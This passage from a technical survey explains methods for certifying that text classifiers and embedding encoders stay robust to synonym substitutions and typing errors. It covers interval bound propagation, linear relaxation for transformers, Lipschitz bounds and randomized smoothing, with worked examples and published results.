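Certified training also changed which attacks succeeded. Many successful attacks on the normally trained network changed a lot of words. After certified training, the attack either succeeded with a couple of changes or failed, and it succeeded mostly on reviews that the network had classified with low confidence before the attack.

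The benefit was smaller for natural language inference, where only the second of two sentences could change and there were far fewer variants. A model that adds up the word vectors of each sentence had 75.0 percent accuracy under attack after certified training, compared with 68.5 percent after training on random variants and 40.5 percent after normal training. IBP could certify 72.7 percent for the model with certified training but only 7.7 percent for the one trained on random variants. If the later step needs a proof, the gap in certified accuracy matters more than the 6.5-point gap under attack.

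Huang and colleagues tested shallow convolutional networks on single sentences from film reviews and on news articles. They took synonyms from a paraphrase database and simulated typing errors by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They allowed up to three changes in a film sentence and two in a news article. The table shows accuracy on the original texts, followed by the share of texts that the network classified correctly in every permitted variant.

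| Training | Film sentences, typing errors | Film sentences, synonyms | News, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% / 10.3% | 84.8% / 69.8% | 89.5% / 65.1% |
| Adversarial examples | 79.0% / 25.8% | 85.0% / 74.6% | 90.5% / 81.6% |
| Certified, with the simplex | 74.2% / 73.1% | 81.7% / 76.5% | 87.6% / 87.1% |

The second figures come from exhaustive checking, so they measure true robustness regardless of how tight the intervals are. Certified training helped greatly against typing errors in film sentences. For synonyms, it gained only 1.9 points over adversarial training and lost 3.3 points on the original sentences. Adversarial training may be the better choice for synonyms if nobody needs a certificate, or if the substitution sets are small enough to check exhaustively.

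### The cost in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged inputs) fell in all of these experiments. Jia and colleagues' convolutional network dropped from 89 to 81 percent on film reviews, and their model that sums word vectors dropped from 83 to 79 percent on inference. The certified film-review network reached only 86 percent on its own training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long.

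Newer methods have only partly reduced this drawback. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four methods on images, tuning each with the same automated search. Two of them, SABR and MTL-IBP, combine interval bounds with adversarial examples. SABR bounds only a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full region, so its training loss is not a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss. A separate verifier therefore has to certify the finished network.

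These newer methods were clearly better when the permitted changes were small. For larger changes to images in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, all four gave similar results, and plain IBP was among the best choices for users who wanted higher clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled. They also found that researchers commonly choose their settings on the test data, which inflates published results. Results on images may not carry over to word substitutions, but it is reasonable to expect a similar trade-off.

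Certified training also changes the encoder's weights and therefore its embeddings. If the encoder is already in use, the operator would have to encode every stored document again and check that search quality is still acceptable.

### Contexts of any length

The compounding can also occur over the length of a text. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a state, a fixed-size list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. IBP can bound the state after each update with a constant amount of computation per token. Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked when these bounds remain useful for texts of any length in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*.

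The answer depends on how the state changes. In Mamba, a widely used state-space model, and in minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, each number h in the state follows its own rule:

new h = a × old h + u

Here a is a decay factor between 0 and 1, and u is what the current token adds. Because a is never negative, the largest old value of h gives the largest new value, and the smallest gives the smallest. Interval propagation therefore adds no looseness from one token to the next, given the ranges of a and u at each step. If a is 0.9 and u is uncertain by ±0.01, the uncertainty in h approaches ±0.1 and never exceeds it.

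IBP can still lose precision when it computes the ranges of a and u, and how much it loses depends heavily on how the model was trained. For very small input changes, Xie and Alanwar compared the loss of margin that IBP computes with the loss implied by the network's actual sensitivity. IBP overstated the loss by a factor of 508 to 178,000 for normally trained models, but only by a factor of about 2 after certified training. These factors hardly changed with text length.

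Other state-space models rotate pairs of state numbers as they shrink them, which can make box bounds useless. In Xie and Alanwar's example, each step multiplies the state by 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15 percent. If each token contributes an uncertainty of size ε, the true state never gets longer than about 4.7ε, but the radius of the box is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) after t tokens, or about 200 million times ε after 100 tokens. Disks avoid this problem because a rotated disk is still a disk. In trained models of this type, the box bounds exceeded the computer's number range on almost every document with at least 1,024 tokens of added context, while the disk bounds stayed finite.

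LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs, are also difficult to bound with intervals. Their gates depend on the previous state, and the intervals can grow even when the true effect of a change dies out. In the trained models, interval bounds could not certify robustness to even a tiny change to a single token 128 or more tokens before the end.

Xie and Alanwar also trained models on film reviews with synonym sets like those of Jia and colleagues. The certificates had to hold for the review alone and with any number of copies of a given passage in front of it, with synonyms allowed throughout. Normally trained models had no certified reviews. In a first study with standard certified training, three types of model had certificates for 38.5 to 59 percent of reviews without added context, but their clean accuracy was only 62 to 68 percent. The Mamba and minGRU-type models lost their certificates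 when the context was infinitely long.

Slow state numbers caused most of these failures. In both designs, a number that decays slowly also takes in little from each token. If its decay factor is 0.99999, its uncertainty reaches only about 0.5 percent of its eventual size within 512 tokens, the length of the longest training reviews. Training on these reviews can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by slowing a number's decay, without reducing its uncertainty over an endless context.

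In a second study, Xie and Alanwar added the bound for unlimited context to the training loss and limited how slowly the state could decay. The minGRU-type model then reached 83.7 percent clean accuracy and certified 72.2 percent of reviews for every number of copies. This result held when they rechecked it allowing for rounding errors. Without added context, the model certified about 75 percent, close to what Jia and colleagues' convolutional network achieved on whole reviews in 2019. Mamba did worse, with clean accuracy below 78 percent in two of three training runs.

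The limit on slow decay also restricts what the model can retain. When 4,096 neutral words followed a review, these models retained no detectable trace of the review. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of one passage, not arbitrary contexts. Xie and Alanwar could not certify any reviews when the context could be any sequence drawn from a set of eight tokens. Their models have only two layers and no pretraining, and are much smaller than the encoders that search systems use.

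## Tighter deterministic bounds for transformers and other encoders

Interval bound propagation (IBP) could not certify the small network from the previous section because it bounds each quantity by two constants, which don't capture how different quantities depend on the same words. Linear relaxation instead bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of the input. If a word change raises one term and lowers another, the two effects can then cancel, as they do in the real network. Most deterministic certificates for transformers use some form of linear relaxation. Other methods bound how fast the output can change as the text changes. These bounds often take less computation, but they have produced proofs mainly for simpler encoders.

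### Lines instead of constants

The small network computes

margin = 2 relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2

with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.5 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.3. Intervals gave a lower bound of −0.2, although the true minimum is 0.1.

The input of the first ReLU is always positive, so its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. The input of the second ranges from −0.1 to 0.6. ReLU is convex, so over this range its graph lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, (−0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The slope of this line is 0.6/0.7, or 6/7, which gives

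relu(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1).

The margin subtracts this ReLU, so an upper bound on it gives a lower bound on the margin:

margin ≥ 2(x₁ + x₂) − (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) + 0.2 ≈ (8/7)x₁ + (20/7)x₂ + 0.114

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −0.1, where the bound is about 0.057. This is above zero, so the label can't change. The bound is below 0.1 only because the line gives 0.343 at that corner, where the ReLU gives 0.3.

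The last formula contains the word vector, so we can evaluate it at the permitted words instead of over the whole box. It gives 0.743 for "cheap", 1.2 for "inexpensive" and 0.4 for "affordable". The smallest value, 0.4, equals the true minimum over the three words.

For the 20-word query, this makes it easy to account for a limit of two replacements. Suppose linear relaxation gives a lower bound on the similarity that is a sum of one term per word, plus a constant. For each position, we compute how much each of the eight substitutes lowers that word's term and keep the largest drop. Subtracting the two largest of these drops from the original query's bound gives a lower bound for every text with at most two replacements. If the original query's bound is 0.83 and the two drops are 0.03 and 0.02, the similarity can't fall below 0.78, so the document passes. Finding the drops takes 160 small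 calculations.

ReLU also needs a linear lower bound when its coefficient is positive. If its input z can be negative or positive, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. No single α is best everywhere, and a line with α above 0 can give a looser bound than the constant 0 because it drops below zero when z is negative. A program can compute both kinds of bound and keep the tighter one.

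### CROWN and zonotopes

The calculation above started at the margin and replaced each ReLU with a line until only the input remained. The 2018 algorithm CROWN does this for networks of any depth. At each layer, it uses the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where the coefficient is negative.

Affine layers don't loosen the bounds in this scheme, because multiplying their matrices preserves the signs of the weights. The previous section described a layer that rotates a square, for which the interval radius reached 4,096 after 24 layers. Every two of these layers multiply to the identity, so backward substitution gives the correct radius of 1.

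A zonotope gets a similar effect by going forwards. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the small network, x₁ = 0.35 + 0.15e₁ and x₂ = 0.10 + 0.20e₂. The sum and the difference both contain e₁ and e₂, so the zonotope still records that they depend on the same inputs. The second ReLU adds a noise term e₃ for the error of its linear approximation. The margin becomes

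0.8429 + 0.1714e₁ + 0.5714e₂ − 0.0429e₃,

which has a minimum of about 0.057, the same as before.

Nonlinear operations keep adding noise terms to a zonotope, so a deep network soon has too many of them. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues brought zonotopes to transformers in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes two of their techniques. One reduces the number of noise terms to save time. The other uses the fact that attention weights must add up to 1, which rules out combinations that a looser bound would allow.

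The number of noise terms also matters for recurrent encoders. For LSTMs and GRUs, where intervals soon fail, Xie and Alanwar found that keeping more noise terms let zonotopes work further back in the text.

### What makes attention difficult

A self-attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called its query (unrelated to the search query), key and value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. A softmax turns each token's scores into weights, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

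Replacing one word changes that word's query, key and value, and from the next layer on it can change every other token's too. Self-attention therefore multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers, first to compute the attention scores and then to compute the weighted average of the values, and the softmax divides by an uncertain sum. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first method for bounding the results of all these operations.

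**Products.** Suppose a query coordinate q lies between q₋ and q₊, and a key coordinate k between k₋ and k₊. Neither q − q₋ nor k − k₋ can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on qk that is linear in q and k:

qk ≥ k₋q + q₋k − q₋k₋

The same argument with (q − q₋)(k₊ − k) gives an upper bound:

qk ≤ k₊q + q₋k − k₊q₋

For example, suppose a word substitution can move a number t anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, with q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t. The product of q and k is 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval bounds let q and k vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives a range of 0.25 to 2.25. The linear bounds are 0.75 from below and 1.25 + t from above, which gives a range of 0.75 to 1.75. The lower limit is exact, but the upper one is still too high.

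**Softmax.** Shi and colleagues split the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential is convex, so a line through its endpoints bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. The lower bound on the sum of the exponentials must stay positive, because the softmax divides by that sum. If a score ranges from 0 to 4, the tangent at the midpoint is about −7.4 at 0. The lower bound on the sum could then reach zero, and the sum's reciprocal would have no upper bound. Shi and colleagues keep the tangent positive by choosing a point of tangency less than 1 above the lowest possible score.

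*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives curved bounds for the softmax and uses their tangent planes as linear bounds. These are tighter than the earlier linear bounds for attention networks that recognize handwritten digits and for a transformer trained on SST, a dataset of short sentences from film reviews.

**Layer normalization** subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on squares, and the best linear lower bound on a square is zero if the number could be positive or negative. When many coordinates are like this, the lower bound on the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives enormous upper bounds.

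Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the division from their models. For a one-layer model on Yelp reviews, this raised the certified distance from 0.13 percent to 48 percent of the distance to the nearest word that flips the label, while accuracy fell only from 91.7 to 91.5 percent. However, this changes the model, so it doesn't help certify an encoder already in use.

### How far the bounds reach in a transformer

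Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with one to three transformer layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. They looked for the largest ball around one word's vector in which the label provably stays the same. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that flips the label. The table gives average Euclidean distances for ten sentences per dataset, each with at most 32 tokens.

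| Dataset | Layers | Nearest word that flips the label | Certified with linear bounds | Certified with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The linear bounds are better by a factor of more than a thousand for one layer and about 100 million or more for three, but they also get worse with depth. On Yelp, the certified distance fell from 48 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest harmful word as the model grew from one layer to three, while the distance to that word hardly changed. Loose bounds may not account for the whole gap between the two distances, since a closer point that isn't a word might also flip the label. But that doesn't easily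 explain why the gap grows so quickly with depth.

The certified distances at least vary sensibly from word to word. The smallest were for words such as "terrible", "great" and "best", and the largest were mostly for full stops and words such as "the". An operator could use them to find the words in a query whose synonyms need the closest checking.

Speed depends on the direction of the calculation. Backward substitution through attention tracks every pair of positions, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the text's length. Shi and colleagues therefore calculated forwards through the attention layers and backwards through everything else, which removes one factor of the length. On small Yelp models, the forward-only method took about 12 seconds and gave a certified distance of 0.599, the backward-only method took 140 seconds and gave 0.947, and the combination took 26 seconds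 and gave 0.946.

Shi and colleagues derived their rules by hand for one kind of transformer. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a tool that automates this for general networks. It treats a network as a graph of elementary operations and can bound the value at any node under many kinds of permitted change. This is useful for encoders without labels. To certify the search query, one can add the dot product with the stored document vector as a final operation and compute a lower bound on it. One can also bound each coordinate of the embedding and combine the results into a drift bound R, as with intervals. The bounds for a deep transformer are still only as tight as the rules for its operations.

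### A refinement from 2026

In the example with q = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, the upper bound on the product was 1.25 + t, which reaches 1.75. Starting from (q₊ − q)(k − k₋) instead gives another valid upper bound:

qk ≤ k₋q + q₊k − q₊k₋

Here it equals 1.25 − t, which also reaches 1.75. But the average of two upper bounds is still an upper bound, and averaging these two cancels t. This gives 1.25, which is much closer to the true maximum of 1.

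Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, build their method, BuFFeT, on this idea. For each product in the attention scores, they allow any mix

(1 − α) × first bound + α × second bound

with α between 0 and 1. The method of Shi and colleagues is the special case α = 0. Liu and colleagues noticed that choosing α is the same problem as choosing the slope of the lower line under a ReLU, which researchers had already studied for years. They tried two solutions. A quick rule picks α = 0 or α = 1 for each product. A slower version adjusts all the α values step by step with Adam, the optimizer that people commonly use to train neural networks. It stops as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive. Every α in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so stopping early or optimizing badly can lose a certificate but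 never produce a false one.

They tested ten sentiment models on 140 tasks each, again looking for the largest certified ball around a single word's vector. The models had one, two, three or six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Two more were versions of TinyBERT, a compact form of BERT with four layers and vectors of 312 numbers. The table shows the average time to find the ball on two NVIDIA A6000 graphics processors.

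| Model | Dataset | Shi and colleagues' method | Quick rule | Optimized α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | SST | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | SST | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | SST | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| 6 layers | Yelp | 8.1 s | 9.4 s | 673 s |
| TinyBERT | SST | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

For one layer, the refinement made little difference. For six layers, the certified balls were up to 1.8 times as large with the quick rule and up to 3.6 times as large with optimization. For TinyBERT, they were up to about 2.7 times as large. Typical gains were smaller. The quick rule did worse than the older method on a few tasks, and optimization did worse on one.

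The optimized method is most useful when the older one fails narrowly. In one Yelp task, the older method gave a negative margin, and the optimized one raised it above zero after about 800 steps. It makes sense to run the older, faster method on every input and the slower, optimized one only on inputs left undecided.

These results don't yet certify robustness to synonym substitutions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the embedding gap and suggest combining their method with regions built from real variants, like those of Casadio and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also test changes to only one word at a time.

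### Bounding the rate of change

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. If we know K for the margin between two labels, dividing the margin by K gives the distance the input can move before the label might change. The encoder has to run only once, however large the substitution set is.

For text, the difficulty is to find a distance that makes sense both for words on a page and for the vectors inside the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance for the text. Inside the network they use an extension of it, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing one vector by another costs the distance between them. Their method, LipsLev, covers classifiers that consist of convolutional layers with ReLU, a sum over all positions and a final linear layer. For a predicted label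 y and another label y′, the margin changes by at most

‖w_y − w_y′‖ × M(K₁) × … × M(K_l) × M(E)

per edit. The first factor is the distance between the two labels' weight vectors (in the norm dual to the one used for the layers). M(E) is the most that one edit can cost at the input, which is the length of the longest input vector or the largest distance between any two, whichever is greater. M(Kᵢ) adds up the norms of the weight matrices that layer i applies at the different places in its window, because one changed input vector affects several neighbouring outputs.

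If the margin over the closest competing label is 2.4 and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1, two edits cannot change the label. Ordinary training makes this product far too large for the method to work, so training has to keep it small. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps the constant of the whole network at 1 or less.

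On AG-News, LipsLev verified accuracies of 38.80 percent at distance 1 and 13.93 percent at distance 2, at least four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods could. These accuracies are proven to hold for every possible edit within those distances. However, each edit changes only a single character, so two edits cover many typing errors but hardly any synonyms.

Without its first factor, the same inequality gives a drift bound for embeddings, because it limits how far the summed vector before the final layer can move. For a convolutional encoder that reads whole words, we could also replace M(E) with the largest distance between any word and its listed substitutes. Suppose this distance is 0.4, the layers' constants multiply to 1, and the summed vector of the 20-word query has length 10. Two replacements then move the vector by at most 0.8, or about 0.08 after scaling to length 1.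 This is within the margin of 0.09, so the document would pass.

#### Growth bounds

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* uses a growth-bound matrix instead of a Lipschitz constant, which is one number for all directions. The matrix has a separate entry Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input coordinate j. When each coordinate j shifts by δⱼ, output i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

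The paper derives the matrix for three kinds of layer. In a convolutional layer with max pooling, an entry is the largest absolute weight that can connect the input to the output at any position. In S4, a state-space model, it is the absolute value of an entry in a product of the layer's matrices. In an LSTM, it is computed from the largest and smallest slopes that the gates allow. Training then minimizes the sum of all entries along with the ordinary loss. This sum fell from 96.5 to 45.3 for a bidirectional LSTM, and from about 10,500 to 4,000 for a convolutional network.

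The inequality is sound, but the paper's main result doesn't use it. The 84.3 percent "certified robust accuracy" reported on IMDB reviews is the accuracy that remained under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of synonyms. The 67.6 percent reported for IBP, which the paper uses as a comparison, is also an attack result. Certifying a review would require adding up Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| for the permitted synonyms and comparing the total with the margin. For an LSTM or S4 model, it would also require carrying the bound through every word, because the formulas describe a single step that takes the previous state as given.

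*S-GBT*, in which Bouri and colleagues extend the method to curvature, has a similar problem. It adds the term ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ| to the bound, where Tᵢⱼₖ limits how fast the slopes can change. It covers LSTM cells and convolutional layers with a smooth activation such as tanh. A ReLU network has zero curvature almost everywhere, so the extra term provides no training signal.

With the same matrix M, the new bound can't be tighter than the old one, because M already limits the slope over the whole region and adding a positive term only widens the interval. For example, the slope of x² between −1 and 1 is at most 2, so the first-order bound on the change from x = 0 to x = 0.5 is 1. The curvature is also 2, so the second-order formula gives 1.25, while the true change is 0.25. Using the slope at the starting point, which is zero, with the curvature term would give exactly 0.25. That version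 could be much tighter than the growth-bound matrix, but it is not the formula in the paper. Training with the curvature penalty may still produce smaller bounds, because it produces a different network.

The reported 90.7 percent on Yahoo questions is again accuracy under the PSO attack, measured only on questions the model had first classified correctly. The model's clean accuracy was 63.3 percent, so its accuracy under attack on all questions would be about 57 percent. The growth-bound matrix's figure of 67.3 percent comes from the earlier paper, which sampled test questions at random. If that sample included questions the model got wrong, the claimed gain of 23.4 points is actually a loss of about 10.

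Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, apply first-order bounds to self-attention. Their tensor A limits how fast each output coordinate can change with each input coordinate, across all tokens. An output coordinate can therefore change by at most the sum of A times |δ| over all input coordinates, where δ is the change in the input. When they used A to train BERT-base, its accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack rose from 10.3 to 85.3 percent. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, which uses the growth-bound matrix, reports a larger gain for a BERT-based model, from 10.3 to 90.6 percent. These gains may be worthwhile, but they measure accuracy under attack and don't prove robustness. The inequality for attention covers one layer at a time, so a proof for BERT-base would need to combine the bounds for all 12 layers, including the normalization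 and feed-forward parts between them.

### Choosing a method

For a small substitution set, the best choice is often to run every variant. This gives an exact answer and works for any encoder without changing the model. The 20-word query has 12,321 texts, which take about 12 seconds for an encoder that processes 1,000 short texts per second. Shi and colleagues ran a separate calculation for each choice of positions, which means 190 calculations for the pairs in a 20-word text. At 11 seconds each, the time for a six-layer model, these would take about 35 minutes and give a looser answer. With five replacements instead of two, running every variant would take about six days, so bounds become worth considering.

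| Encoder and texts | What to try first | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|
| Any encoder, up to perhaps 100,000 variants | Run every variant | One run per variant |
| Convolutional, synonyms | IBP with certified training | About two runs |
| Convolutional, one or two typing errors | LipsLev, with its own training | One run |
| Mamba or minGRU, long texts | IBP with certified training | Constant per token |
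| LSTM or GRU | Zonotopes | Grows with the number of noise terms |
| Transformer with up to about six layers, short texts | Linear relaxation, then optimized α if it narrowly fails | Seconds, then minutes |

Exact methods for transformers also exist. *Are Transformers More Robust?* finds the smallest harmful change to the input, rather than a bound on it, for transformers that replace the softmax with a simpler function. Liu and colleagues consider this approach less scalable than linear relaxation.

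In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out BERT because nobody could bound it tightly. In 2025, Chen and colleagues certified most sentences for an eight-block model, but only 12 percent for one with ten blocks. In 2026, Liu and colleagues stopped at six layers for their own models and four for TinyBERT. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and many encoders in current search systems are larger. The main obstacle is that the bounds get looser with every layer. Computing time matters less, since a six-layer model takes only minutes even with optimization. For an encoder of BERT's size, the computation would probably finish in a reasonable time but certify almost nothing.

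## Smoothing with a synonym table

Randomized smoothing avoids the loose bounds of deep networks because it does not analyze the layers. It alters the text at random many times, runs the original network (the base model) on each altered copy, and returns the label that most copies get. The certificate covers only this vote, called the smoothed model, so the system has to use the smoothed model instead of the base model.

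### Why the vote can't shift far

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard form of the method for images, which adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. Their proof assumes nothing about the base model. SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, replaces words at random instead, which makes the argument simpler.

Suppose "cheap" is the only word that can change. The method makes each copy by replacing it with a word drawn from a list of ten. If a user writes "inexpensive" instead, the method draws from that word's list of ten, which shares nine words with the first. Nine-tenths of the copies are then the same texts in both cases, and the base model gives them the same labels. Only the remaining tenth can differ, so the share of votes for any label changes by at most 0.1. If 70 percent of the original's copies are labeled "positive",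 at least 60 percent of the altered text's copies are too, so "positive" keeps its majority.

Smoothing works even if the base model is erratic on individual texts, because it only has to estimate an average, and the error of that estimate is easy to bound. It doesn't have to find the damaging texts, as an attack does. The overlap between the synonym lists then covers every permitted substitution, so none of them has to be tested.

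### The bound for several replacements

SAFER gives each word a synonym set and a replacement set. The synonym set contains the words that an attacker or another user may put in its place. The replacement set, which is usually larger, contains the words SAFER draws from when it makes random copies of the text. For each word x, SAFER computes the share of x's replacement set that also belongs to each synonym's replacement set, and takes the smallest share as q. If "cheap" has 100 replacement words and the synonym with the least overlap shares 95 of them, q is 0.95.

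The method draws a replacement for every position independently, and Ye and colleagues require a word and its synonyms to have replacement sets of equal size. The bound follows in four steps:

1. A copy of the original is also a possible copy of the altered text if, at every changed position, the drawn word belongs to both replacement sets. The probability of this is the product of the overlaps at the changed positions. Call it π.
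2. Because the sets have equal sizes, each shared copy is equally likely to come from either text. The shared copies therefore contribute the same amount to a label's vote share in both cases.
3. The other copies contribute between 0 and 1 − π in each case, so the vote share can shift by at most 1 − π.
4. In the worst case, someone picks the positions with the smallest overlaps and the least similar synonym at each. If R words may change, the largest possible shift is 1 minus the product of the R smallest values of q.

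The top label's vote share can fall by as much as the shift, and the runner-up's can rise by the same amount. The label is therefore safe if the gap between their shares is more than twice the shift. With two labels, the top label needs a share above 0.5 plus the shift.

For example, a text might have two possible labels and three changeable words, with overlaps of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. If all three words may change, the product of the overlaps is 0.812 and the shift is 0.188, so the top label needs a vote share above 0.688 to be certified. If at most two may change, the product includes only the two smallest overlaps, 0.90 and 0.95. The shift falls to 0.145 and the required share to 0.645.

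Ye and colleagues also prove that no one can improve this bound using the vote shares alone. For any pair of top shares, they construct a base model whose vote shifts by the full amount. Ordinary models are unlikely to be this contrived, so many texts that fail the test are probably robust.

### Choosing the replacement sets

The overlaps have to be very close to 1 for long texts. If 200 words of a film review can change and each has an overlap of 0.99, the product is only 0.13. The shift is then 0.87, which is too large to certify the prediction even if the vote is unanimous.

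SAFER avoids this problem by grouping all words connected by a chain of synonyms, then using the K words in the group closest to the original word as its replacement set. If a group has fewer than K words, every word in it has the whole group as its replacement set, so the overlap between synonyms' sets is exactly 1. An attacker can swap words within such a group without affecting the vote, so only words in larger groups contribute to the shift.

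Raising K brings more groups under the limit and increases the overlap in the rest, but it also lets the copies stray further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on IMDB reviews with a convolutional network:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 points |
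| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 points |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 points |

At K = 1,000, almost every correct prediction is certified, but far fewer predictions are correct. The best value of K in this test was 100.

Smoothing redraws every word in each copy, even if the certificate only has to cover two replacements. A word with 100 equally likely replacements keeps its original form in about one copy in 100. A long review has enough redundancy to survive this, but a 20-word search query could easily become a query about something else. The document at similarity 0.84 might then lose the vote even though the original query passes.

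Keeping the original word in more of the copies would make the vote more accurate but also easier to shift. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, call uniform draws unrealistic and make close synonyms more likely than distant ones. With unequal probabilities, the overlap at a position is found by taking each word's probability under the original text and under the substituted text, and summing the smaller of the two over all words. In a group of two words, uniform draws give an overlap of 1. If each word instead stays as it is in 60 percent of copies, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

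The base model needs to handle altered text, so Ye and colleagues trained theirs on randomly altered sentences. For BERT, they trained only the top layer this way and left the rest unchanged. The bound holds without this training, but the model's votes may then be scattered across classes.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can run the base model on every possible copy, so the true vote share has to be estimated. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with the shift for word replacements added, is as follows:

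1. Draw a small number of copies, for example 100, and pick the label that gets the most votes.
2. Draw a larger number of fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on the label's true vote share that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. Subtract the shift. If the result is above 0.5, certify the label. Otherwise abstain.

The estimate uses fresh copies because the label picked in the first step may have led partly by chance. Counting the same votes again could make the estimate too high.

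The usual lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. The table shows this bound for the text with a shift of 0.188, using α = 0.001.

| Copies | Votes for the label | Lower bound | After the shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 0.705 | 0.517 | Certified |
| 1,000 | 720 | 0.674 | 0.486 | Abstain |
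| 10,000 | 7,200 | 0.706 | 0.518 | Certified |
| 100 | 100 | 0.933 | 0.745 | Certified |

An observed share of 72 percent is above the required 68.8 percent, but with 1,000 copies the difference could be due to chance. The same share among 10,000 copies would be enough to show that the true share is above the requirement. When all n votes agree, the lower bound on the true share is α^(1/n), so 100 copies are enough for an easy case.

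Ye and colleagues used a cruder test in their experiments. They drew a single sample of 5,000 copies, set α to 1 percent and bounded the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how far the vote share is from one half. In the example, their test requires 3,554 votes, while the Clopper–Pearson bound at the same α requires about 3,515. They knew the true label and tested only whether it was certified, so they didn't need a separate sample to pick the label.

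With more than two labels, step 4 is stricter than necessary because it treats all votes for other labels as if they went to one rival. Suppose the top label has 60 percent of the votes and four others have 10 percent each. The gap to the runner-up is 0.5, which is more than twice 0.188, but step 4 still fails because 0.60 minus 0.188 is 0.412, below 0.5. To use the gap, a program needs bounds for all labels that hold simultaneously. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets them by computing each Clopper–Pearson interval at α divided by the number of labels.

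The system can still abstain when a label is certified. With 750 votes out of 1,000, the certificate guarantees only that the label keeps about 51.7 percent of the vote after the worst substitution. The running system estimates its vote from a sample, and it would need roughly 10,000 copies or more to distinguish 51.7 percent from a tie at this confidence level. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this to make the system abstain often. An operator who also wants the system to answer reliably should therefore require more than a bare majority after the worst substitution.

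### Adding error probabilities

If each certificate is wrong with probability at most α, the probability that at least one of k certificates is wrong is at most kα, even if the errors are related. For a hundred certificates at α = 0.001, this probability could be up to 10 percent. To keep the total at 0.1 percent, the Bonferroni correction divides it by 100, so each certificate needs α = 0.00001. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), which certifies many outputs at once, also describes the Holm correction. It is never worse than Bonferroni and often allows more certificates at the same total error.

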